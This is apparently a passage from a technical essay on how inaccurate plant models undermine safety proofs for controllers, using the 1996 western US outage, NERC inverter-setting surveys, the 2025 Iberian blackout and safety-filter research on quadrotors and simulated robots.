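Instruments on a large grid record voltage, frequency and power flows during a disturbance. Engineers can then simulate the same sequence of faults in a model of the grid and compare the results with the recordings. The best-documented comparison is for a 1996 outage in western North America. Newer evidence comes from North American solar, wind and battery plants, and from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Conventional controls ran the equipment in all these cases, but a safety filter or a reachability analysis would start from the same kind of model.

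### August 1996: a stable model of an unstable grid

On the afternoon of 10 August 1996, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and flashed over. The 1,300 MW it had been carrying moved to other lines and loaded some of them to 115% of their thermal limit. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. The power flow between the Northwest and California began to swing about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and just over a minute later the lines to California disconnected. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

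Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated these events in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission. Their first simulation used western utilities' standard planning data. In it, the swings died away, the voltage did not sag, and the dip in frequency after the McNary trips was only 60% as deep as the recorded one.

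The damping ratio, ζ, measures how fast an oscillation dies away. Each swing is e^(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the previous one, so swings shrink when the ratio is positive and grow when it is negative. Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of the consultancy Powertech Labs, who studied the same outage, put the ratio in the standard model at 8.1%, which would make each swing 60% as large as the one before. On the real grid, the ratio was near zero at first and fell to −7.62% shortly before the break-up, when each swing was 62% larger than the last.

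Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings:

- **The direct-current line to Los Angeles.** The standard model gave it two terminals and simple controls. The real line had four, and when the voltage around it sagged, its controls changed mode and fed the oscillation.
- **Automatic generation control.** This system orders selected plants to raise their output after a loss of generation, and simulations usually left it out. On the day, much of the extra power came from plants on the upper Columbia River, which put more load on lines that were already under strain.
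- **Steam turbines.** In the model, large steam plants raised their output as soon as the frequency fell. Many real boilers need minutes to respond. With this response removed, the simulated frequency closely followed the recorded one.
- **Voltage control on the lower Columbia.** Several plants gave less voltage support than the model assumed, in one case because an operator had intervened.
- **Loads.** The model treated customers in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. Kosterev and colleagues replaced part of this load with electric motors, since it was a hot Saturday with air conditioners and irrigation pumps running.

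After the first four changes the simulated grid still had more damping than the real one. The new loads closed most of the gap.

| Stage | Recorded | Simulated, after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation begins | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| Other plants have raised their output | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

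The match is good, but Kosterev and colleagues already knew the outcome they had to match, and they estimated the number of motors from the weather and the region. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur reported that they had reproduced the growing swings without motors by assuming that more of the load draws constant power whatever the voltage, as all of it does in Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's models. Kosterev and colleagues replied that this assumption had no physical basis, and that a model fitted to one condition may fit others badly.

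The two groups also recommended different remedies. In the Powertech model, retuning the stabilisers at three plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the outage. Both remedies might have worked, but a designer of a safety filter needs to know how the grid will respond to each command, and two models that reproduce the same recording can predict different responses.

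John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory contributed measurements of the same oscillation from earlier in the day.

| Time on 10 August | Event | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10:52 | Operators briefly switch in a large braking resistor | 8.4% |
| 14:52 | A 500-kilovolt line trips | 3.7% |
| 15:42 | The line near the tree trips | 3.5% |
| 15:47 | Growing oscillation begins | −3.1% |
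| 15:48 | Oscillation just before the break-up | −6.3% |

In the morning, the real damping was close to the standard model's 8.1%. By mid-afternoon it had fallen by more than half, almost an hour before the final sequence began. A validation test at 10:52 would probably have made the model look accurate. Hauer proposed watching such measurements continuously to guard against errors in calculated limits. The Bonneville Power Administration later began a project to send small test signals through the direct-current line and compute the damping from the grid's response.

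### What the western utilities changed afterwards

The planning data came from the individual utilities, and the outage revealed how little anyone had checked it. The Western Systems Coordinating Council, the utilities' reliability organisation, began testing power plants throughout the region so that engineers could compare each generator's measured behaviour with its model. The utilities also began to recalculate their transfer limits every season. They lowered one operating limit by 150 MW for the summer of 1997 because the standard software could not yet represent the direct-current line properly. This reduction was a safety margin for a known model error, like the lower shut-off threshold for the tank.

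Hauer wrote that a working group of the same council had reported nearly all of the modelling problems before the outage, after a large study between 1988 and 1994. Kosterev and colleagues confirmed that the council had approved recommendations from its working groups without carrying them out.

It is less clear how much the model errors contributed to the outage. NASPI, a North American group that promotes precise grid measurements, lists inaccurate models among the contributing factors. Kosterev and colleagues also blame lines that were out of service, low generation on the lower Columbia and the McNary trips, without which the grid would have stayed stable in their simulation. But operators used studies based on the standard model to decide how much power the lines could safely carry, and that model showed plenty of damping.

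### Solar, wind and battery plants that disconnect unexpectedly

A test of a hydroelectric generator stays informative for years because the generator's behaviour depends largely on heavy machinery that changes slowly. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, whose response to a disturbance depends mainly on software. A technician can change that software in minutes, and two plants with identical hardware can behave quite differently.

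The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, has analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which many such plants unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totalled nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024 (NERC, 2025). NERC says poor models and poor study practices contributed, though the number of these plants also grew over the period.

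Planning studies had not predicted the disturbances. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) reports that NERC could not replicate them in later studies either, so even knowing what had happened, its engineers had no models that would reproduce the events. In 1996, by contrast, five changes were enough to make the model match the recordings.

To find out why, NERC asked plant owners for their settings and compared them with the models. For 150 plants, it checked four versions of each setting:

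- the value that the owner reported as installed in the field;
- the value that the owner typed in as model data;
- the value in the model file that the owner submitted;
- the value in the interconnection-wide model, which planners use to study a whole synchronised grid.

One of these settings is an on/off flag that determines whether the plant adjusts its output when the frequency changes. The droop gain sets how strongly it responds once the frequency leaves the deadband, the range in which the plant doesn't respond. With a gain of 20, a 100 MW plant cuts its output by 10 MW when the frequency is 0.3 Hz above the top of the deadband. This is because 0.3 Hz is 0.5% of 60 Hz, and 20 × 0.5% is 10%. Two voltage thresholds determine when the plant switches to a special mode for riding through a disturbance, and this switch strongly affects the current the plant injects.

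| Setting | Field entry matches owner's model file | Field entry matches interconnection-wide model | Owner's file matches interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| Droop gain, high frequency | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Droop gain, low frequency | 41% | 46% | 70% |
| Deadband, low frequency | 42% | 35% | 68% |
| Deadband, high frequency | 40% | 33% | 70% |
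| Threshold for low-voltage mode | 38% | 27% | 69% |
| Threshold for high-voltage mode | 52% | 37% | 66% |

Much of the 87% agreement on the on/off flag could arise by chance, since two lists that each mark a random 90% of plants as "off" would agree on 82% of them. The rate is also low for a proof that needs the flag to be right at ten plants. If each flag has an 87% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, so P(not A) in the two-term bound would be at least 75%. The proof would not apply if even one flag were wrong, though the error may well be harmless.

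The figures for the other settings may make the models look worse than they are. NERC did not inspect the plants, so the "field" values are only what owners reported, and many owners needed help from manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. Some mismatches are probably clerical, because the model data that owners typed in should be identical to the data in their model files, yet for the high-frequency droop gain the two agreed at only 69% of plants. The tables also show only how many values matched, not how large the differences were, so a droop gain of 19 instead of 20 would count as a mismatch even though it would hardly matter.

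The sample could also make the models look more accurate than they are. So few owners replied at first that NERC extended the deadline by two months, and owners who still could not find their settings are unlikely to have more accurate models than those who could. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the owners' files often disagreed with the interconnection-wide models, which contain the same kind of data.

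The survey also found a problem with protection settings, which disconnect a plant when voltage or frequency goes too far from normal. About two-thirds of these settings were stricter than the inverters required, so the software would disconnect plants when their hardware could have stayed connected.

NERC responded in May 2025 with a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. In it, NERC asked planners to compare plants already in operation with their models and correct the differences. It asked owners to check changes against the model before making them in the field, and to make sure that firmware updates do not reset control settings to factory values. Owners and planners had to report their progress by 18 August 2025, and NERC was to send FERC an anonymised summary. But there is no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions, and NERC had already found that owners were not following its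 voluntary guidelines. Binding standards were in development at the time under an earlier FERC order.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. The briefing that accompanied the panel's conclusions, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the collapse Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage.

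Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network in every cycle without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. A long line supplies reactive power when it is lightly loaded, and so raises the voltage. The collapse developed as follows:

- **12:03 to 12:08.** Power flows oscillated at 0.63 Hz. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, attributes this to faulty controls at a solar plant.
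- **12:19 to 12:22.** A slower oscillation at 0.21 Hz followed, in which Iberia swung against eastern Europe. During these episodes operators reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines and reduced the flow to France. This damped the oscillations, but the lines now carried less power each, so the voltage rose.
- **12:32:57.** A transformer trip disconnected 355 MW of generation in Granada. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
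- **12:33:16 and 12:33:17.** Solar, solar-thermal and wind plants with 727 MW, then another 928 MW, disconnected in the southwest and in Segovia.
- **12:33:19.** The frequency was falling, and Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. These worked, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes can make an overvoltage worse. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with plants on the grid, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute.

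The panel found that little was holding the voltage down. Renewable plants in Spain kept a fixed ratio between reactive and active power, so they did not absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose, and absorbed less whenever they cut their output. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had to manually connect reactors, which are devices that absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying.

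Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. A common protection setting disconnects a plant after one second above 440 kV (1.10 times the nominal voltage), which is only 5 kV above Spain's limit. Many protection settings did not meet the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

### What the investigators could simulate

Red Eléctrica (2026), the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, points out that, according to the panel's report, all the operators' security analyses found that the grid met the security criteria. The main criterion, N-1, requires the grid to survive the failure of any single element. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation, which amounts to N-9.

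The blackout does not show that the models were inaccurate, because a correct model can pass an N-1 test on a grid that would collapse after nine failures. In its briefing, ENTSO-E does not list an inaccurate model among the causes, and it mentions modelling only in the recommendations, under oscillations. The panel does find that equipment did not do what the rules required. If the operators' models assumed compliance, they were wrong about those plants, but this is conjecture because the contents of the models are not public.

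According to EPRI, outdated model results could also have misled operators. Control rooms typically rerun their security analysis every 5 or 10 minutes, and fast switching can change the grid between runs. Spanish operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. But EPRI adds that no public report documents which analysis tools they had or how those tools performed.

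The investigators also used simulations to test what would have prevented the collapse. In a simulation Red Eléctrica ran for its own report in June 2025, the cascade does not happen if conventional plants follow the voltage-control rule. The company has an interest in this result, because it places responsibility on the generators, but panel members from outside the company, who have no such interest, later reached the same conclusion with their own simulations. UKERC, a British energy research centre, quotes another result from the final report, that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia.

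These conclusions depend on the accuracy of the simulated voltages. Kosterev and colleagues published recorded and simulated values side by side, which allowed Powertech's engineers to dispute the fit. ENTSO-E's briefing contains no such comparison. Researchers could not check the voltages independently either, because the operators had not released their official measurements to them when Lara, Kroposki and colleagues reviewed the evidence for a US national laboratory in *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*.

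The panel had incomplete recordings of the event. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that it could not identify why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. Many events happened so close together that their order could not be established from insufficiently synchronised clocks. Some took place in parts of the grid that the transmission operators cannot observe, and the panel warns that its list of trips may be incomplete. According to Ebre Digital, eight companies refused to let Red Eléctrica pass on their data, while 33 generating companies agreed. Digital Substation reports that there were too few synchronised recorders to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

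With so many gaps, a simulation can reproduce the overall rise in voltage and still get the reason for an individual trip wrong. The conclusion about reactive power is probably still right, since it agrees with the physics and with the recorded rise in voltage. The role of the oscillations is less certain, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España calls it unclear even after the final report.

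A simulation of a different grid shows how sensitive such results can be to small model errors. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) tests the overvoltage mechanism on an artificial 2,000-bus network in ANDES, the simulator that Albustami and colleagues used for their filter. Plants in the model disconnect after one second at 1.10 times nominal voltage. In one case, the most exposed plant ended a 60-second run at 1.0999996 times nominal. A model error of less than one part in a million could have pushed it over the threshold, and when one plant disconnects, the voltage rises at every other plant.

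### Which errors a wider bound could cover

In the tank example, the engineers repaired the proof by replacing a single inflow figure with a bound that allowed for error. This remedy suits some of the four kinds of failure in the grid cases better than others.

**Wrong parameters** are the easiest errors for a proof to cover. If a model has a droop gain of 20 and nobody trusts the figure, the proof can allow for every value from 0 to 20. This reduces the capacity that a safety filter can rely on. At a gain of 20, plants rated at 1,000 MW in total would cut their output by 100 MW when the frequency is 0.3 Hz above the deadband. A filter that allows for a gain of zero needs another source for that 100 MW. The range also has to include the real value, and NERC's tables do not show how far off the settings were.

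**Missing equipment behaviour** is harder to handle. The standard model of 1996 left out the direct-current line's mode change and automatic generation control. An error bound around its damping ratio of 8.1% would have had to extend almost 16 percentage points below that figure to include the −7.62% that occurred. Any range that includes zero allows swings that never die away, so no one could use it to prove the grid stable. Wider bounds work for missing behaviour only if its effects stay small. Once engineers know what is missing, they can lower a limit as a stopgap, as the western utilities did in 1997, but the lasting solution is to add the behaviour to the model. Overvoltage trips also belong in this category. The grid filter's theorem assumes smooth equations, and a plant that disconnects at a threshold violates that assumption however accurately engineers know the threshold.

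**Undocumented changes after commissioning** make a correct model wrong. A bound covers these changes if it includes every value the equipment can be set to, including factory defaults. A narrower bound based on measurements at commissioning becomes unreliable with the next firmware update. The five largest manufacturers account for 83.1% of the capacity in NERC's survey, so a single faulty update could alter a large part of the fleet in the same direction, and the errors would not average out. Owners therefore need to track changes, or someone has to compare the model with measurements while the plant runs.

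**Conditions outside the studied range** can cause failures that a model misses even when all its parameters are right. The analyses before the Iberian blackout covered single failures, and a more cautious droop gain would not have extended them to combinations of nine. That requires studying a larger set of disturbances, which grows very fast. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs, and more than 10²¹ combinations of nine. No one can simulate them all, and a reachability analysis that allowed any nine elements to fail at once would probably find no safe operating point.

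High voltage disconnected many of the Spanish plants, and each disconnection raised the voltage further, so the plants did not fail in a random combination. If the model includes the plants' protection, engineers can study this as one scenario by letting the voltage rise and disconnecting each plant when the voltage reaches that plant's setting. They need the actual field settings to do this, but in NERC's sample, the two voltage thresholds in the interconnection-wide model matched the owners' field entries at only 27% and 37% of plants.

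## Controllers that allow for errors in their model or watch for them

An engineer who expects the plant model to be wrong can design the controller to allow for the error. If the error has a known limit, the engineer can tighten the safety condition enough to cover the largest possible error. If the limit is unknown, the controller can estimate it from data, but the safety guarantee then holds only with some probability. The controller can also compare the model with measurements during operation and switch to a safer mode when they differ.

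### A margin for a bounded error

The grid in the earlier example behaves like a single generator, with an inertia constant of 4 s and a limit of 0.5 Hz on its frequency deviation, x. Its safety filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh, with h = 0.25 − x² and α = 1 per second. If the filter acts continuously and can change the power balance by any amount, the frequency stays within the limit even when the inertia constant is wrong, because the filter permits no power deficit at the limit. An error in measuring the deficit can still take the frequency past the limit.

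Suppose the real deficit is always 0.01 per unit larger than the measured one, and the controller keeps asking for the largest deficit the filter allows. The frequency stops falling only when the real deficit is zero, and there the meters show a surplus of 0.01. If y is the number of hertz below nominal, the filter first insists on that surplus when

2y × 6.25 × 0.01 = y² − 0.25,

which gives y ≈ 0.57. The frequency settles 0.07 Hz beyond the limit.

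The unseen deficit pulls the frequency down by 6.25 × 0.01 = 0.0625 Hz every second. To keep the frequency within the limit again, the filter can calculate as though the frequency were always moving towards the limit 0.0625 Hz per second faster than the measurements indicate. It then requires a measured surplus of 0.01 at the limit, where the real balance is zero. This margin restricts the controller even when the measurement is right. The controller can then hold the frequency no further than 0.44 Hz from nominal, and at 0.4 Hz from nominal the largest deficit it may run drops from 0.018 to 0.008 per unit.

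The same reasoning works for any barrier function. Suppose the real dh/dt is never more than ε below the value the filter calculates. Then

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε = −α(h + ε/α).

The quantity h + ε/α now stays at or above zero, as h did when the model was exact, so the plant stays where h ≥ −ε/α. A bounded error therefore enlarges the safe set by a bounded amount, a property called input-to-state safety. If the filter instead enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε, the original safe set is invariant again. The plant is guaranteed to stay in the enlarged set only if the error bound still holds just outside the original limit and the filter can still enforce its condition there.

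| Unmeasured deficit (per unit) | Final deviation with α = 1 | Final deviation with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.51 Hz | 0.50 Hz |
| 0.01 | 0.57 Hz | 0.51 Hz |
| 0.10 | 1.43 Hz | 0.64 Hz |

The drawback of a larger α is that it lets the controller approach the limit faster. At 0.4 Hz, a filter with α = 5 permits a deficit of 0.09 per unit, which pulls the frequency down by 0.56 Hz per second. The filter then has a fraction of a second to remove the deficit, and a real turbine is too slow for that.

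The last row of the table shows that a bounded enlargement can be worth little. A deviation of 1.43 Hz is bounded, but protective relays would have disconnected equipment long before the deviation grew that large. Unexpected disconnections on real grids have been large enough for this to matter, and a margin sized for metering errors would not cover them.

### Estimating the error during flight

A bound on model error must be wide enough for the proof to apply, but if it is too wide, the controller can hardly do anything. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that works out this bound from its own measurements. They tested the method on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m while a learning algorithm practised flying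 it. Their model of the quadrotor has two variables, height and vertical speed, plus a term d for all the forces the model leaves out.

For a given bound on d, a computer finds the safe set by solving a game. One player chooses the thrust to try to keep the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling, while an imaginary opponent chooses the worst d within the bound. The solution is a safety function V, which gives the clearance that the best thrust can guarantee from each state. The learning algorithm may apply any thrust while V is positive. When V reaches zero, a safe controller takes over and applies the best thrust from the game.

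The game allows for the limited power of real motors, which the one-generator example ignored. But the computer has to calculate V at closely spaced points covering every combination of the variables, so the work grows very fast with the number of variables. The calculation is easy for two variables but much harder for a power grid, which has dozens.

Fisac and colleagues estimate d with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats the unknown force as a random function with similar values at similar states. At each state it gives an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and large elsewhere. They set the bounds 1.96 standard deviations above and below the estimate, a range that should contain the true force with 95% probability.

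The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bounds hold at all states at once is lower. If the errors at 20 states were independent, all 20 bounds would hold only 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real figure is higher.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound does not have to be right everywhere. Suppose it is wrong close to the floor but correct at every state where V is 0.3 m. A quadrotor that starts with a larger V can then always keep at least 0.3 m of clearance, because the safe controller can stop V from falling below that level. It is hard to know whether such a level exists, because calculating the probability that the bound holds along a whole level takes so much computation that standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 sample points. In the experiments, the quadrotor therefore used a simpler check that gives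 only a local guarantee. It calculated the probability that the bound was right at its current state, and the safe controller took over when this probability dropped too low.

In one test, the learning algorithm started with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The safe controller stopped the fall just above the floor with full thrust, and about a minute later the algorithm could roughly follow the intended path. In another test, the new bound that the quadrotor computed from 10 s of flight data was too narrow. New measurements soon came close to its edge, the calculated probability dropped, and the safe controller kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better bound was ready.

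In the hardest test, the experimenters switched on a fan near the floor 45 s into the flight, which violated the Gaussian process's assumption that d is a fixed function of height and speed. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the safe controller took over as soon as the measurements stopped fitting the model, and the quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

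This is good evidence that checking the model helps, though it comes from one small vehicle in one room. The test setup also favoured the safe controller, because the fan's effect was strongest near the floor and climbing moved the quadrotor away from the disturbance. The safe controller uses the old model to choose the safer direction, so climbing could have made things worse if the disturbance had grown with height.

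### A backup plan with a stated probability

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that checks a learning controller's actions without computing the whole safe set. Before each action, the filter looks for a backup plan, a sequence of commands that would lead from the predicted next state to a set of states already known to be safe. For a car, the plan might be to brake to a low speed. If the filter finds a plan, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter changes the action as little as it can, and it can always fall back on the plan from the previous step.

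A backup plan ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely, whereas Malik's one-step shield had no known safe action at the end of its look-ahead. If the model is exact, the filter always has a valid plan, because it can follow the rest of its previous plan and then switch to that controller.

When the model is inexact, the filter plans for a tube of possible paths instead of a single path. Wabersich and colleagues split the error into a fixed but unknown modelling error and random noise. The modelling error must stay inside a given set with at least a stated probability, for all states and commands at once. The noise must be independent from step to step and always follow the same distribution.

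A bad draw of noise lasts one step, but if the fixed error lies outside the set assumed for it, it stays outside, and repeated operation gives it more chances to do harm. The same happens if the plant changes after the engineers have collected their data, because the method assumes that the plant's equations stay the same.

The certificate also limits the probability of an unsafe state at each time step separately, so it doesn't give a utility the probability over a year of operation. If the probability were 1% at each step and the steps were independent, a plant would have a 63% chance of at least one unsafe state within 100 steps.

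### Margins from a record of past errors

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose an operator has recorded 99 errors in the calculated power balance and wants a bound that the next error will exceed at most 2% of the time. The operator multiplies 99 + 1 by 0.98 to get 98, and uses the 98th smallest error as the bound. If that error is 0.01 per unit, the frequency filter can use it as its margin.

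The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors, including the new one, is equally likely. This condition is hard to meet on a working grid, because errors measured a moment apart resemble each other and a firmware update can make next week's errors larger than any on record.

The rule also needs a lot of data when the allowed failure probability is small. A bound that fails at most once in a million predictions requires 999,999 recorded errors. At a 2% failure rate, a filter that recalculates every 0.02 s, or 50 times a second, would have too small a margin about once a second. Most of these failures would be harmless, because the frequency is usually far from the limit.

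An adaptive version adjusts the bound as new errors arrive, so that the long-run share of failures stays near the target. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies it to simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties change from one run to the next. The program first estimates the robot's current behaviour from its recent movements. It then predicts the next state for each of several candidate actions and subtracts a conformal margin from the predicted clearance. It picks one of the best actions that still have clearance after the subtraction, or the least bad action if none do.

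Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds its bound and ε accounts for steps on which no safe action is available. With δ at 2% and ε at 5%, the limit is 6.9%. They assume a value for δ and do not prove that the error bound will keep holding when conditions change.

To test that, they trained the robots with each hidden property between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them among more obstacles with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, kept violations low while the robots still did their tasks well. Two rival methods also had few violations, but their robots did their tasks less well. The training and testing were all in simulation, and Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when conditions go beyond what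 the training data cover.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include randomness in the barrier condition by requiring that the expected value of h after the next step be at least κ times its present value, with κ between 0 and 1. They use this condition and a limit on how much h varies at each step to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps.

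Suppose h starts at 0.5, does not fall on average, and has Gaussian fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step. The chance of leaving the safe set within 100 steps is at most about 0.1%. For 1,000 steps the bound rises to about 30%, because small random changes have longer to add up. Infrastructure that runs for decades therefore needs a controller that pushes h back up when it falls.

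Kaypak and colleagues' controller learns both the plant model and the function h from data. Their theorem requires the condition to hold for the real plant, but the controller can only enforce it in the learned model. To allow for the difference, they train several neural networks on different samples of the data and use all of them for predictions. The networks' predictions differ where the data support more than one answer, but the networks can all be wrong in the same way about conditions the data don't cover.

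The two-term bound applies to learned error bounds too. Let B be the event that the assumptions about the data hold, and A, as before, the event that the assumptions of the proof hold. Then

P(not A) ≤ P(not B) + P(not A | B).

Conformal prediction supplies the second term. If that term is 2% and there is a 10% chance that the plant has changed since the operator recorded the errors, the combined figure is 12%. More data from before the change won't reduce it.

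### Monitors derived from the proof

The two-term bound treats every false assumption as leading to an accident. A monitor with a good fallback can make an accident less likely when an assumption is false. If an assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and the monitor and fallback prevent the accident nine times out of ten, that assumption's contribution to the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%.

It is easy to monitor the wrong thing. An alarm that sounds when the tank's level passes 10 m is useless, because the water is already going over the edge. Mitsch and Platzer developed a method, ModelPlex, that derives the monitor from the plant model used in the proof. It looks for a formula that is true only if some behaviour of the model leads from the previous reading to the present one, and a theorem prover checks that the formula is right. For the tank with an exact level sensor, this gives two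 checks:

- **Command.** The controller may leave the inlet open only if the reading is 9.5 m or less.
- **Physics.** The level may have risen by at most 0.5 m since the last reading if the inlet was open, and not at all if it was shut.

As long as both checks succeed, the safety proof applies to the real tank's behavior. ModelPlex extends an older design called Simplex, in which a simple controller takes over when a monitor finds a problem with a complex one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct and checks the physics as well as the commands.

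The check on commands can stop a bad command before it reaches the valve, so it suits a learned controller well. The check on the physics can detect an error only through its effects. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback can keep the system safe in both cases, but for an error in the physics the fallback has to step in when the deviation starts. A monitor that compares readings detects the deviation only at the end of the interval.

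### Whether the alarm comes in time

Suppose the tank's inlet really raises the level by 0.12 m per minute. If the tank starts filling at 5 m, the next reading is 5.6 m. The rise exceeds 0.5 m, so the monitor raises the alarm with more than 4 m to spare. But if the supply pressure increases just after a reading of 9.5 m, the next reading is 10.1 m, and the alarm comes after the overflow.

More frequent readings allow a higher shut-off threshold. If the engineers are sure that the inflow can never exceed 0.20 m per minute but have no monitor, they have to lower the threshold to 9 m, since the level could rise 1 m in 5 minutes. With a monitor that reads the level every 30 s and shuts the inlet if it has risen by more than 0.05 m since the last reading, the worst case is a rise of 0.05 m in each of nine intervals and 0.10 m, the most the inflow limit allows, in the tenth. The total is 0.55 m,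 so a threshold of 9.45 m is enough. The monitor recovers 0.45 m of storage, but the calculation still depends on the limit of 0.20 m per minute.

Inaccurate sensors can hide an error in the model altogether. If the level sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m, a rise of 0.5 m can look like 0.6 m, so the monitor has to accept 0.6 m. The true inflow of 0.12 m per minute causes exactly this rise, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings might never raise an alarm.

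Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying information forward from one reading to the next. Over two intervals, the model and the sensor error together can explain a rise of at most 1.1 m, but the readings show a rise of 1.2 m. In their own example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed. The simple monitor reacts only to a sudden jump in the measurements, whereas the monitor with a memory detects a gradual drift.

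Both versions assume that the sensor stays within its stated accuracy. If an instrument always reads one metre too low, the differences between its readings are still correct, so neither version detects the error. A monitor of this kind could therefore miss a sensor that had come loose, as happened at Taum Sauk, unless a second instrument gave a conflicting reading.

Some model errors don't affect the measurements until it is too late. If a solar plant disconnects at 440 kV but the model assumes 460 kV, the model fits every measurement taken below 440 kV, and the first evidence of the error is the disconnection itself. For such errors, an operator learns more from checking the plant's settings than from watching its behaviour. A monitor works better for errors that are always present, such as a wrong inflow rate, or that grow slowly.

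### Why the fallback needs a model too

When the tank's monitor raises the alarm, the fallback is to shut the inlet. This relies on the second line of the plant model, that the level does not rise with the inlet shut. If the high inflow comes from a valve that no longer closes fully, that line is wrong too, and the fault that triggered the alarm also makes the fallback fail.

Proving that the fallback is safe therefore requires a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Where no such limit is available, Mitsch and Platzer describe the fallback as a best effort to reduce the danger. Such a fallback may still be useful, but it cannot be part of the proof.

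Shutting a valve is an unusually good fallback because it relies on only one fact about the plant. A power grid has no equivalent, since shutting it down would cause the blackout its operators want to prevent, and the right response depends on what is wrong. Disconnecting customers helps when the frequency is too low but can make an overvoltage worse. The natural fallback for a learned grid controller is the conventional control system it replaced. Engineers know that system's behaviour from long experience, although conventional controls were among the things modelled incorrectly in 1996.

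Fulton and Platzer's method for controllers that learn by trial and error responds differently when the monitor finds a discrepancy. It lifts the restriction to proven actions and rewards the learner for bringing the system back to behaviour that fits the model. In experiments this often worked quickly. The reasoning is that a proof about the wrong model gives no grounds for preferring one action to another. For critical infrastructure, though, this is a worrying choice, because it gives the learner the most freedom when the plant is least understood.

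### Several candidate models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a controller that starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. The controller discards any candidate that a measurement contradicts.

Suppose the candidate inflows for the tank are exactly 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 m per minute. The corresponding shut-off thresholds are 9.5, 9.4 and 9.25 m, so the controller starts with 9.25 m, which is safe for all three. If the level then rises by 0.6 m in the first 5 minutes, only the 0.12 m inflow fits, and the controller can raise the threshold to 9.4 m. It gives up some storage at first and regains part of it as it learns. Fulton and Platzer also have a version that favours safe actions whose results will distinguish between the candidates.

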